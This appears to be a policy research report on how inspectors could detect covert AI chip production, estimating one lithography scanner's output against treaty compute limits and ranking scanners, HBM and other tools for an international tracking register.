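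This comparison overstates EUV's advantage, because the wafers still need immersion scanners for other layers. If each EUV pass replaces three immersion passes, the 61,000 wafers would need one EUV scanner and about 0.7 of an immersion scanner, or 1.7 scanners in total. Without EUV, they would need about 2.5 immersion scanners, roughly 1.5 times as many. That ratio is at the low end of AEI's estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much scanner time per wafer as TSMC does. The better yield increases the advantage by about the same factor again. For a 7-nanometre AI chip, a hidden immersion scanner is nearly as worrying as a hidden EUV scanner, though EUV matters more for denser chips.

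### Why knowing where the scanners are is not enough

AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone. If one owner had all 90, it could print the dice for 100,000 AI chips using 0.3 percent of the scanners' time. Every scanner would stay at its registered address, so a location check would not detect the diversion. ASML's advertised uptime allows for almost 3 percent downtime, ten times what the diversion would take. On the pessimistic values, the diversion would take 2.7 percent of the scanners' time, which is still within that margin.

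Location records would still reveal a missing scanner, which is valuable because a single scanner can print so many chips. But to catch a diversion this small, inspectors under an international agreement would also need evidence of what the declared scanners had printed.

### What else a covert producer would need

A scanner can't make chips without many other tools. According to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month has more than 5,000 pieces of equipment. One immersion scanner can process about 2,000 wafers a month, so a fab built around it would proportionately need about 100 machines. The real number would be higher, because even a small fab needs at least one of every kind of machine, and without spares a single breakdown would stop the line. SEMI says a wafer takes an average of four months to pass through the larger fab. A team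 that found a mistake in its process might have to wait most of that time to learn whether a correction had worked.

This delay is one reason that yields improve slowly. At one defect per square centimetre, only about one in 800 of the 910C's dice would work, and the scanner that could support 380,000 AI chips would support just over 1,200. A newly assembled covert fab might well start with that many defects or more. Its engineers could choose smaller dice, as Huawei has for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026. That chip has two dice of about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. At the same defect density, nearly 2 percent of dice that size would work, which is much better, but the chips would still be very expensive to make.

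Even SMIC's yields are uncertain. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of the dice for a Huawei phone processor work. The same defect density would give the 910C's much larger dice a yield of about 18 percent, less than half the central value in the table.

Memory is the tightest limit at present. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM from foreign suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. They expected CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. The 380,000 AI chips that one hidden scanner could support would need 3 million stacks, more than the whole country's expected production.

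A covert producer might use memory other than HBM. Epoch AI believes that one version of the Ascend 950 doesn't use HBM, and estimates that Huawei plans to make 750,000 chips of that version in 2026. Their memory moves data more slowly, so Huawei has aimed them at processing users' prompts, which is one stage of running a model. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for training leading models with current methods, and for serving them at large scale. A state that wanted secret chips for training would presumably still look for HBM, though it might accept poor performance if it had no other choice.

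Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the dice and memory then survive packaging, which would reduce 380,000 AI chips to about 300,000.

These obstacles are much greater for a secret fab than for a known one. SMIC already has the other tools, the engineers and years of experience with the process. If it diverted a few thousand wafers from phone processors to undeclared AI chips, it would have to hide the memory and packaging, but it wouldn't have to learn how to make the dies. The 380,000 figure is therefore a fairly realistic upper limit for diversion at a working fab, but a new covert fab might reach it only after several years of success.

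### Comparison with estimates of Chinese output

AEI calculates that the scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7-nanometre wafers. It starts from a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes per scanner per year, or 275 an hour nonstop. With the central values above, 90 scanners could process 2.2 million wafers a year, enough for 34 million 910Cs. Published estimates of Huawei's actual output are far lower.

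| Estimate | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 805,000 Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AEI, Huawei's target for 2026 | 1.6 million dice, or 800,000 two-die chips |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million Ascend chips |

Another forecast, by the bank JP Morgan and reported by 3DTested, was that Huawei would get 800,000 to 850,000 large dice from Chinese producers in 2026, only half of the target AEI gives. Epoch AI's total is much higher than the others, partly because it includes chips without HBM and partly because it counts Huawei's remaining foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to go into only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, which is close to the earlier forecast by Patel and colleagues.

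Huawei's target of 1.6 million dice would require about 51,000 wafers, which would take a little over two immersion scanners to process. China has several hundred of these scanners. Most of the gap is because fabs use their scanners for other products, including memory, phone processors and older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives Huawei's AI chips a fairly small share of its advanced capacity, since phone processors are better business and yields on large dice are poor.

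Estimates of that capacity also differ widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also say that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dice a month. That cannot be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million of its dice, of which perhaps 630,000 would work.

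TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei for a much lower national figure, fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a plan to reach 100,000 within one to two years. If both sources mean wafers per month, they differ by at least 25,000. Some of that gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output, but the full gap equals the annual capacity of about 12 immersion scanners at the central values. Outside estimates for known Chinese fabs therefore differ by far more than one hidden scanner could add.

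More recent reports suggest that supply is growing but remains short. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* noted that a second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, may be making several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of the year. TSMC makes 1.3 million wafers of all kinds a month, but 4,000 would be enough for some 750,000 910Cs a year if Hua Hong matched SMIC's yield and could get the memory.

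The gap between lithography capacity and finished AI chips will probably narrow. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Scarce memory will therefore probably become a weaker safeguard against covert production within a few years.

### How much computing power one scanner represents

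A count of Ascend chips can mislead because each is weaker than an H100. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak computing speed by the H100's, and its totals for 2026 imply about 0.8 H100-equivalents for an Ascend 910C. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At 60 percent, one immersion scanner could support production of about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year.

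The Ascend 950 gives a similar result. A wafer holds about 143 of its smaller dice, and at SMIC's estimated defect density 57 percent of them would work. However, the chip uses SMIC's newest 7-nanometre process, which *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes as relying on aggressive multi-patterning. If this doubles the passes to 100 per wafer, one scanner could print enough dice for 490,000 chips a year. Each chip counts as about half an H100, so the total would be roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

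For comparison, the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025, Colossus 1, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest, and Epoch AI estimates it has 1,475,000. One scanner would need six and a half years to support production of that many.

The table compares these amounts with the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. It uses the central values for the 910C and counts each chip as 0.6 H100-equivalents. The electricity figures are scaled from a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the data centre has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

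| Amount of computing power | H100-equivalents | Wafers | Time on one immersion scanner | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster | 16 | 2 | 40 minutes | 34 kW |
| Enough for a banned training run in about a week | 1,600 | 170 | 2.5 days | 3.4 MW |
| 100,000 Ascend 910Cs | 60,000 | 6,300 | 3 months | 130 MW |
| Equivalent of Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 156,000 | 6.5 years | 3,100 MW |

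Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so seven boxes could hold enough dies for a serious violation of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. With 60,000 H100-equivalents working as efficiently as the draft's figures assume, a state could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about five hours.

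Ascend chips might do much worse. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a later model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia hardware. But a state with tens of thousands of hidden chips could still finish a banned run in a couple of days, even if the chips lost nine-tenths of their performance.

### How much missed capacity a regime could tolerate

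Under a treaty as strict as the MIRI draft, inspectors could not safely miss even one working production line. To rule out 1,600 hidden H100-equivalents a year by checking how declared fabs used their scanners, inspectors could leave at most two and a half days of one scanner's time unaccounted for each year across the whole country. If the country had 90 scanners, that would be less than one ten-thousandth of their total time.

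Such a treaty would have to catch small violations at some other point. The 1,600 H100-equivalents would take about 2,700 finished AI chips and more than 21,000 stacks of HBM. That many stacks is about 1 percent of the output that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026. At current volumes, accounting for memory would therefore be easier than accounting for scanners, but still demanding. Monitoring electricity use would help little, because many ordinary industrial sites also use 3.4 megawatts.

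Inspectors could tolerate more covert production if an agreement were meant only to prevent training on the scale of today's largest data centres. A covert producer with one scanner would need years to make enough chips for that, and then thousands of megawatts to run them. Failing to detect one scanner for a year might be acceptable, but failing to detect ten would not, because they could make more than 2 million H100-equivalents in that time if the producer could get enough memory.

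How much chipmaking capacity inspectors can safely miss also depends on how many chips are already hidden. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals almost three years of one scanner's potential output. If inspectors start with that much uncertainty about existing chips, one missed scanner would add little to it in the first year. But if AI chips last five years, a single scanner could eventually sustain a hidden stock of more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the capacity inspectors can safely miss shrinks the longer the agreement lasts.

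Supplier states that use export controls have more room for error, because they want to keep China behind and don't need to stop every chip. One scanner's 230,000 H100-equivalents would add about a quarter to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, but would equal only 1 percent of Nvidia's. The largest data centres have also doubled in computing power every seven months since 2024. A fixed amount of covert production would matter less each year if that growth continued, but not under a treaty that halted it.

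While memory remains scarce, an extra scanner may not add any finished AI chips. In that case, missing several scanners would matter less to supplier states than missing one large shipment of HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, and suggests that Huawei could also design chips that need less memory for the same amount of computing. SMIC's wafer output might then become the limit, and each extra scanner would do much more to increase AI chip production.

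## Which tools would be worth tracking

Each scanner is used with around a hundred other machines to turn blank wafers into finished ones, and making an AI chip's memory and package takes more. Inspectors would do better to register only the machines that reveal the most about covert production for the least effort, because each class they add brings more owners, more records to keep correct and more false leads.

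### Six tests

A tool is a good target for tracking if:

- nobody can make an AI chip without it;
- few companies make it, so a few sets of delivery records cover every unit;
- few units exist, so inspectors can check each one;
- it is hard to move or copy;
- it depends on its maker for parts and service, so the maker keeps finding out where it is;
- few makers of ordinary chips use it, so tracking burdens few of them.

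These tests resemble the ones for deciding what to withhold from a rival. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET study of export controls, Khan (2021) considers a chokepoint more robust if the item is tangible and hard to steal or copy, expensive, dependent on unwritten know-how, and available from only a few suppliers. Khan doesn't list the number of units. A government can ban exports of a machine however many exist, but inspectors can follow each one only if the number is manageable.

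The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills reported to be in the American defence package of December 2026, has a simpler test. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot produce themselves, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). This test makes sense for a ban, since withholding tools a rival can already make achieves little. It would be too narrow for an international agreement, because domestically made tools can produce undeclared AI chips just as imported ones can.

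### EUV and immersion scanners

EUV scanners pass nearly every test. ASML is the only maker, and its *Financial performance* records 48 sales in 2025, of which 44 were standard machines and four were High-NA models, whose wider optics print finer lines. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives prices of €170–200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for a High-NA one. The standard price looks a little low, because Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that ASML earned €11.6 billion from EUV systems that year, or about €230 million for each standard machine.

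An EUV machine would be hard to move in secret. Khan describes chipmaking tools as precise, room-sized and easily damaged, and says their makers usually help install them. Few companies own one. Notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It say that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processor dies, and that most AI chips come from its 5-nanometre processes, which probably run at only two or three plants. An international agreement could therefore start its register of EUV machines with a handful of sites.

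EUV scanners fail the test of necessity, however. Chinese fabs already make AI chips without them, and immersion scanners could probably go further. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in 2023, worked through the case of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, whose finest wiring has a half-pitch of 14 nanometres. Multi-patterning that produces four lines from each original one can start from a half-pitch of 56 nanometres. For an immersion scanner, this requires:

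k₁ = 56 × 1.35 ÷ 193 = 0.39

That is well above the physical limit of 0.25. SemiAnalysis expected the process to cost more than EUV but still be affordable for a state like China. A register of EUV scanners alone would miss any covert producer willing to pay the extra cost. Under export controls, it would reveal even less about Chinese production, because China has never received an EUV scanner. It would mainly help suppliers confirm that no scanners had gone missing elsewhere.

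Immersion scanners come from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon. ASML shipped 131 in 2025 and 129 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Zacks puts immersion at 42 percent of ASML's system sales in 2025, which implies an average price of about €78 million. Tracking them would mean following nearly three immersion scanners for every EUV scanner sold, plus many more already working in fabs.

Immersion lithography tools also make many ordinary chips. Khan treats immersion as the main form of lithography for chips of 45 nanometres and below, and the same study's list of the most advanced fabs at those sizes covers 13 companies, including memory makers such as Micron and producers of car electronics such as Renesas. A register would have to cover nearly all of these companies, but that would be feasible for 13 companies or even several dozen.

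A covert producer may not even need immersion scanners. Older "dry" scanners use the same 193-nanometre light without the water, which limits their NA to 0.93. SemiAnalysis calculated that they could still print the finest wiring of a 7-nanometre chip with the same fourfold method, at a k₁ of 0.385. Resolution would therefore not stop the producer, but alignment might, because every extra pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the last. The producer could make older generations of chip instead, but Khan estimates that chips too old to need immersion cost at least 13 times as much as 5-nanometre chips for the same work. No company would choose to pay that, but a state that wanted only 1,600 H100-equivalents for a banned training run might. Inspectors would have a reason to record the most accurate dry scanners too, but to check them less often than immersion scanners.

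The central trade-off in tool tracking is between EUV and immersion scanners. EUV scanners are few, conspicuous and used almost exclusively for advanced chips, but a cheat could make useful AI chips with immersion scanners instead. Immersion scanners are more numerous, and most are used for legitimate production. Tracking both would be worth the extra work, given how much one immersion scanner can print, and would add only about 130 ASML machines a year to a register of about 50. However, an immersion scanner's location alone is little evidence of whether it is being used for covert production.

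A tool's location can still be informative under export controls. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the American rules of October 2022 divided tools into two groups. Eleven types, useful only for advanced chips, needed a licence for any buyer in China. Tools that make both old and new generations needed one only if the particular fab made advanced chips. SMIC could therefore buy such a tool without a licence for a 28-nanometre plant but not for a 14-nanometre plant. The sale does not prevent SMIC from moving the tool later, but a location record would show the move. In 2021 Khan rated this risk as low because nobody had yet diverted chipmaking equipment in China. That judgement now looks dated, because IAPS reports that Huawei has gained access to immersion scanners through affiliates.

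### The machines around the scanner

Every scanner works beside a resist-processing tool, or track, which coats and develops the wafers. SemiAnalysis says that this equipment is entirely Japanese, and Khan likewise names Japan as the only country whose cooperation is needed to control the versions for EUV and immersion. Tracks have received little attention in proposals for AI agreements, but they would be a useful cross-check on the number of scanners. A fab needs roughly one track per scanner, so a buyer with 12 advanced tracks and ten registered scanners would need to explain the difference, which could expose a scanner that had no delivery record.

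Tracking the parts that limit scanner production is another way to find such machines. Khan recommends that the United States and Germany control the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers that go into EUV scanners. ASML's subsidiary Cymer does its light-source engineering in San Diego, and the German company Zeiss supplies optics. Hardly anyone except a scanner maker needs these parts, so tracking them would burden almost no chipmakers. But the parts are smaller than scanners, and legitimate repairs use some of them. SemiAnalysis noted that Zeiss and other firms in ASML's supply chain were expanding in China through joint ventures and technology transfers, which might spread the know-how without any part crossing a border.

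Mass production requires masks, and each set serves only one chip design. According to Khan, the machines that write, inspect and repair masks come mainly from Japan, Germany, Sweden and the United States. But counting mask writers would reveal almost nothing about how many chips were being made, because one set of masks can print thousands of wafers. A finished mask is also small enough to carry by hand, so a covert fab could have its masks made at a declared site or abroad. Electron-beam machines can write directly onto a wafer without a mask, and Khan favoured controlling them to prevent low-volume production of advanced chips. However, they are so slow that even the 170 wafers needed for 1,600 H100-equivalents would be an enormous job.

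Etching, deposition and ion-implantation tools are essential to every fab but make poor targets for tracking. A fab has many of each, IAPS puts the cheapest chipmaking tools at $5–10 million, and the same models often serve old and new generations of chip. Production is also more scattered. CSET found in 2022 that Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, did about half its manufacturing in Singapore, and that its rival Lam Research had opened its largest plant in Malaysia. Compiling complete delivery records would therefore require help from more governments than those of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

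China can also make many of these machines. Zakaria estimates in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that the country makes about 15 percent of the advanced etching tools it needs and 5 to 10 percent of the deposition tools, and that both shares are growing quickly. A covert fab could buy from a domestic supplier without leaving a record abroad. Production of a few specialised machines is more concentrated. According to Khan, tools that etch one layer of atoms at a time come from the United States, Japan and Britain.

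Wafer inspection and measuring tools are a better prospect. American and Japanese companies dominate the market, led by KLA of California. A fab with poor inspection equipment can still print chips, but its engineers would struggle to learn why most of them failed. A new covert fab would need that information badly, so an unexplained order for several inspection tools would be a good lead. Tracking orders would not help much to detect diversion at an established fab, which already has plenty of these machines.

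### Memory and packaging tools

Lithography constrains the production of memory as well as processors. CXMT depends on immersion scanners it has stockpiled from ASML, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). A scanner register would therefore cover much of HBM die production without any special provision for memory.

Etching the holes through the dice, a step special to HBM, is no longer a serious obstacle for China. The holes are 3 to 5 micrometres wide, and Zakaria points to a Chinese machine from AMEC advertised as etching holes as narrow as 1 micrometre. The supply of machines for bonding the dice together is more concentrated. Thermocompression bonders join dice with heat and pressure, and TrendForce relays a report that Hanmi, a South Korean company, has 90 percent of the market for those used for HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. The only Chinese competitor,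 PrecisioNext, had not proved itself in mass production.

A register of Hanmi's bonders would reveal less than the company's share implies. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression to bond one layer at a time, but SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. SK Hynix still buys some Hanmi machines for 12-layer stacks. CXMT is reportedly adopting the SK Hynix method, and Zakaria expects that to slow its production for a while rather than stop it. Neither Zakaria nor AI Frontiers found export controls on the bonding equipment they examined, so suppliers had no licensing records to start a register from.

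Tools for packaging AI chips are even less worth tracking. IAPS judges that China has matched foreign capabilities in packaging and testing. Many of the machines are also fairly simple compared with those in a fab. ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging in 2025, according to I-Connect007, and it uses i-line light, which was already widespread by the mid-1980s. Packaging plants may still be good places to count AI chips.

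The table applies the tests to each class. The entries on copying and burden are rough judgements.

| Tools | Needed to make AI chips? | Main suppliers | Price and annual sales | Hard to copy or run without the maker? | Burden on ordinary chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No, but they raise output and yield | ASML | €170–350 million; 48 in 2025 | Extremely | Small |
| Immersion scanners | In practice, if EUV is unavailable | ASML, Nikon | About €78 million; 131 from ASML in 2025 | Very | Moderate |
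| Resist-processing tools | Yes | Japanese companies | About one per scanner | Very | Moderate |
| Scanner optics and light sources | Only to build or repair scanners | Zeiss, Cymer | No public count | Extremely | Very small |
| Mask writers and inspection | Yes, but masks can come from elsewhere | Japanese, German, Swedish and US companies | No public count | Very | Small |
| Etching, deposition and implantation | Yes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Chinese companies | From $5–10 million; many per scanner | Less each year | Large |
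| Wafer inspection and measurement | For acceptable yields | KLA, Japanese companies | No public count | Very | Large |
| HBM bonders | For HBM, with a choice of methods | Hanmi and others | No public count | Moderately | Small |
| Advanced packaging tools | Yes | Many, including Chinese companies | Varies widely | No | Large |

### Lithography alone or several classes

Khan compares export controls on lithography alone, on a selection of other tools, and on both together. The main argument for controlling lithography alone is that the controls can be precise, because a scanner's specifications indicate which generations of chip it can make, whereas many other machines are used for several generations. A fab that cannot get scanners also has little reason to buy the machines that work alongside them. The United States would need to persuade only the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies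 made more than 99 percent of the world's scanners and similar lithography machines in 2019, according to CSIS.

If the Netherlands refused, Khan's fallback was for the United States and Japan to restrict other tools, such as atomic layer etchers, advanced implanters and inspection equipment. Khan expected this to be more complicated and to work for less time, because China had a better chance of making those tools than scanners. Zakaria's figures for etching suggest Khan was right.

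Restricting both groups would show allies that the United States was sharing the cost, because it makes no EUV or immersion scanners and would be limiting its own companies' sales of other tools. It would also guard against the possibility that China unexpectedly succeeds in lithography. If everything else were still on sale, China could then import the other machines and equip new fabs at once. Under broad controls, it would have to develop all of them in parallel, which would be much harder.

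These arguments are about refusing sales, and only some of them apply to tracking. Precision is still a reason to track scanners. The point about complementary machines loses its force, because a registered scanner has already been sold and its owner can openly buy the rest of the production line. Khan's insurance argument becomes stronger, because a secret fab with an unrecorded scanner would still need tracks, etchers and inspection tools, and each purchase would give inspectors another chance to notice the fab.

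Suppose a covert fab has to acquire machines from three tracked classes, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of detecting each acquisition. If the chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one is:

1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent

That would be a large improvement on 30 percent. But the chances would not really be independent. A state that set up a convincing front company to buy its scanner would probably buy its inspection tools through the same company, so inspectors who missed one purchase would probably miss the others.

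Tracking more types of tools also doesn't help detect diversion at a declared fab, where every machine has a legitimate reason to be present. Diversion is the more urgent problem because a new covert fab would take years to reach good yields.

The drawback of tracking more types of tool, more false alarms, is easier to estimate. Suppose a country has 300 scanners and 100 other chipmaking machines for each. If one register entry in a thousand goes wrong each year, through a mistyped serial number or a late report, inspectors would have to explain a scanner discrepancy about once every three years. Registering the other machines would add 30 discrepancies a year, nearly all innocent, and make it easier to overlook a tool that was really missing.

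Governments have managed broad lists of tools for export controls. Japan has restricted exports of 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, from lithography to cleaning, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. But an official can decide on an export licence once, whereas someone would have to keep a register entry accurate for as long as the machine existed.

American legislators have moved towards a narrower list. The MATCH Act originally named immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers as the minimum for a ban covering all of China, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. An amendment then dropped the blanket ban on the etchers but kept the one on immersion scanners, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports. A tool register could also leave out cryogenic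 etchers with little loss, because they cut very deep, narrow holes chiefly for flash memory, which is not part of an AI chip.

Bans cost far more than registers, as the objections to the MATCH Act illustrate. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JP Morgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable overreach of American jurisdiction. A register would leave ASML free to sell, though its customers might still object to disclosing how many scanners they had and where, since competitors would like to know.

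On balance, inspectors should start with lithography tools and add other tools slowly. Photoresist tracks and scanner parts are the natural first additions, because they provide a separate check on the number of scanners and come from the same few countries.

### Whether memory should come second

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a strong candidate for the next target after lithography. AI Frontiers reports that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97 percent of it. Phones and laptops use other kinds of memory, so HBM is much better evidence of AI chip production than a processor wafer. Monitoring HBM would also burden few makers of ordinary chips.

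Memory is also where China is weakest. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT would need to make roughly three times as many chips to get the same usable output. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, though Huawei was shipping AI chips with its own HBM from a source it did not name. A tracking scheme should be able to identify such a source.

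AI Frontiers forecast higher Chinese output, with about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips. The estimate assumes eight stacks per chip, so the arithmetic works only if these "dies" are finished stacks. Seven million stacks would be three and a half times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT, and the reports from the autumn fit the lower figure better.

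HBM tools are still not a particularly good target. China already makes the etchers, a scanner register would cover the lithography, and a memory maker can choose between bonding methods. More importantly, a covert producer can use memory that someone else made, and even a perfect register of bonders would not reveal this. In the month between the US announcing controls on HBM and the controls taking effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million stacks from Samsung. AI Frontiers also describes how several Taiwanese companies reportedly got around the controls by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it.

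The memory itself is therefore the better second target. Under an international agreement, inspectors could count stacks as they left the HBM plants and compare the total with the number of AI chips that packaging plants completed. Making 100,000 undeclared Ascend 910Cs would leave a gap of 800,000 stacks. Inspectors could also register the bonders at the HBM plants at little extra cost, mainly to estimate how many stacks each plant could make. Supplier states could not count stacks inside China, but they could require SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to account for their own stacks, and could scrutinise exports of products from which HBM is easy to remove.

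### An order of priority

These considerations suggest the following order:

1. Immersion and EUV scanners, in a single register, with lighter checks on the most accurate dry scanners.
2. HBM stacks and the plants that make them, including their bonders.
3. Resist-processing tools, and the optics and light sources for scanners.
4. Wafer inspection tools and mask writers, through delivery records alone.

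Scanners come first because they do best on the tests overall and limit the production of both processor and memory dice. Immersion and EUV scanners belong in the same register, since ASML makes nearly all of both kinds and a cheat denied one would turn to the other. For export controls on China, immersion scanners deserve nearly all the effort. HBM ranks above tracks and parts because it can expose diversion at a declared fab, whereas tracks and parts mostly help to find hidden scanners. Etching, deposition and packaging tools need no international register of their own, although inspectors at a declared fab might want a local inventory.

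This ranking could change within a few years. If China began to make immersion scanners in quantity, ASML's delivery records would cover a smaller share of the relevant machines, and tracks, parts and inspection tools would become higher priorities. Tracking HBM would become less useful if designers found a way to train leading models on chips with ordinary memory. New kinds of lithography might also create gaps in tracking. Khan thought nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern into the resist, could one day become fast enough for mass production.

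Lithography machines will take more work to track. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028. If both increases went ahead, it could build almost 70 percent more machines a year. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need.

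Hybrid bonding could make HBM tools more worth tracking than they are now. It joins dies directly, without solder bumps between them, which makes the stack thinner. AI Frontiers expects it to be critical for future generations of HBM and recommends that the United States consider restricting hybrid bonding machines. If memory makers come to depend on the technique, governments could register the production machines from the first deliveries, which would be much easier than finding them all later.

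## Following a tool from delivery to disposal

Registering a machine at its first delivery is fairly easy because its maker already keeps most of the records. The maker gives each scanner a serial number, ships it to a named customer, sends engineers to install it and usually services it for years. Five toolmakers account for 80 to 85 percent of the market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's October 2025 investigation of tool sales to China. Governments could therefore start a tool register with the records of a few companies. Keeping the register correct would be harder, since a scanner can work for decades and its owner may move, sell or dismantle it without telling anyone.

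### From assembly to dismantling

ASML ships each EUV scanner in roughly 250 crates aboard several Boeing 747s, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*. A register would have to include the packing list as well as the scanner's serial number, because even a single stolen crate might contain a valuable part. Trackers on the crates would reveal a detour, and seals would show whether anyone had opened a crate. At the fab, ASML's engineers could check off the crates and assemble the scanner. Their report that it worked would provide the scanner's first confirmed location for the register.

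A buyer can delay that confirmation by leaving the crates unopened. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) relays claims that China bought as many as 90 ASML machines a year and kept them in warehouses. A scanner in storage produces no logs and needs no repairs, so its maker has no routine reason to visit. Inspectors would have to list it as stored, seal the crates and check them periodically. Seals work better at this stage than at any other, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open the crates before installation.

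Once a scanner is running, every service visit confirms its serial number and location. Orders for spare parts also help, because a fab that declared five scanners but used enough parts for six would have to explain the difference. The maker could require customers to return a worn module before it sends a new one, which would stop them from stockpiling repairable parts. These records become less complete as a tool ages, because owners can often maintain older machines themselves or hire an independent firm.

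The records have failed most clearly when tools are resold. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said in 2024 that he had found tools whose original makers "had no idea where they were after multiple points of sale", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*. Miller explained that a maker often has no direct legal liability for a machine that has been resold several times, so it has little incentive to track it. Regulators also have much less influence once a tool has passed through several distributors in Hong Kong or mainland China.

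Even fairly good reporting would not solve this. If owners reported nine sales out of ten, the register would have a complete history for only about 73 percent (0.9³) of tools sold three times. One remedy would be to forbid makers from servicing a tool or supplying parts for it until its new owner had registered it. Buyers would then have a reason to report the sale themselves.

The owner of a scrapped scanner can sell its lenses, laser and wafer stage separately, and each may help someone repair or copy another machine. A tool's entry in the register should therefore stay open until an inspector has either seen the main modules destroyed or given each one its own entry.

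| Stage | What could follow the tool | Who has the data today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Serial numbers of the tool and its main modules | Toolmaker | Some makers may not report |
| Shipment | Export licence, packing list, trackers and seals on crates | Toolmaker, carrier, customs | Theft or rerouting of single crates |
| Storage | Seals and visits | Buyer | No logs or service visits |
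| Installation | Engineers' report | Toolmaker and buyer | Buyer may install older tools alone |
| Operation | Logs, beacons, cameras, relocation detectors | Buyer, and toolmaker if connected | Buyer controls the building and network |
| Service | Visit reports, part numbers, returned modules | Toolmaker or service firm | Independent repairs |
| Resale | Notices from seller and buyer | Seller, buyer, dealer | Unreported sales |
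| Dismantling | Witnessed destruction, new entries for modules | Owner, sometimes toolmaker | Sale of separate parts |

### Who would keep the register

Under export controls, the supplier states would have to assemble the register from scattered files. American, Dutch and Japanese officials each have licensing records for their own companies, and the companies have the delivery and service records. The House Select Committee recommended that BIS require toolmakers to sell only to final users, notify the bureau of exports and routinely inspect the fabs of their Chinese customers. It also wanted BIS to mandate location tracking on suitable tools. The toolmakers would monitor the locations continually but report them to BIS only when they suspected a violation.

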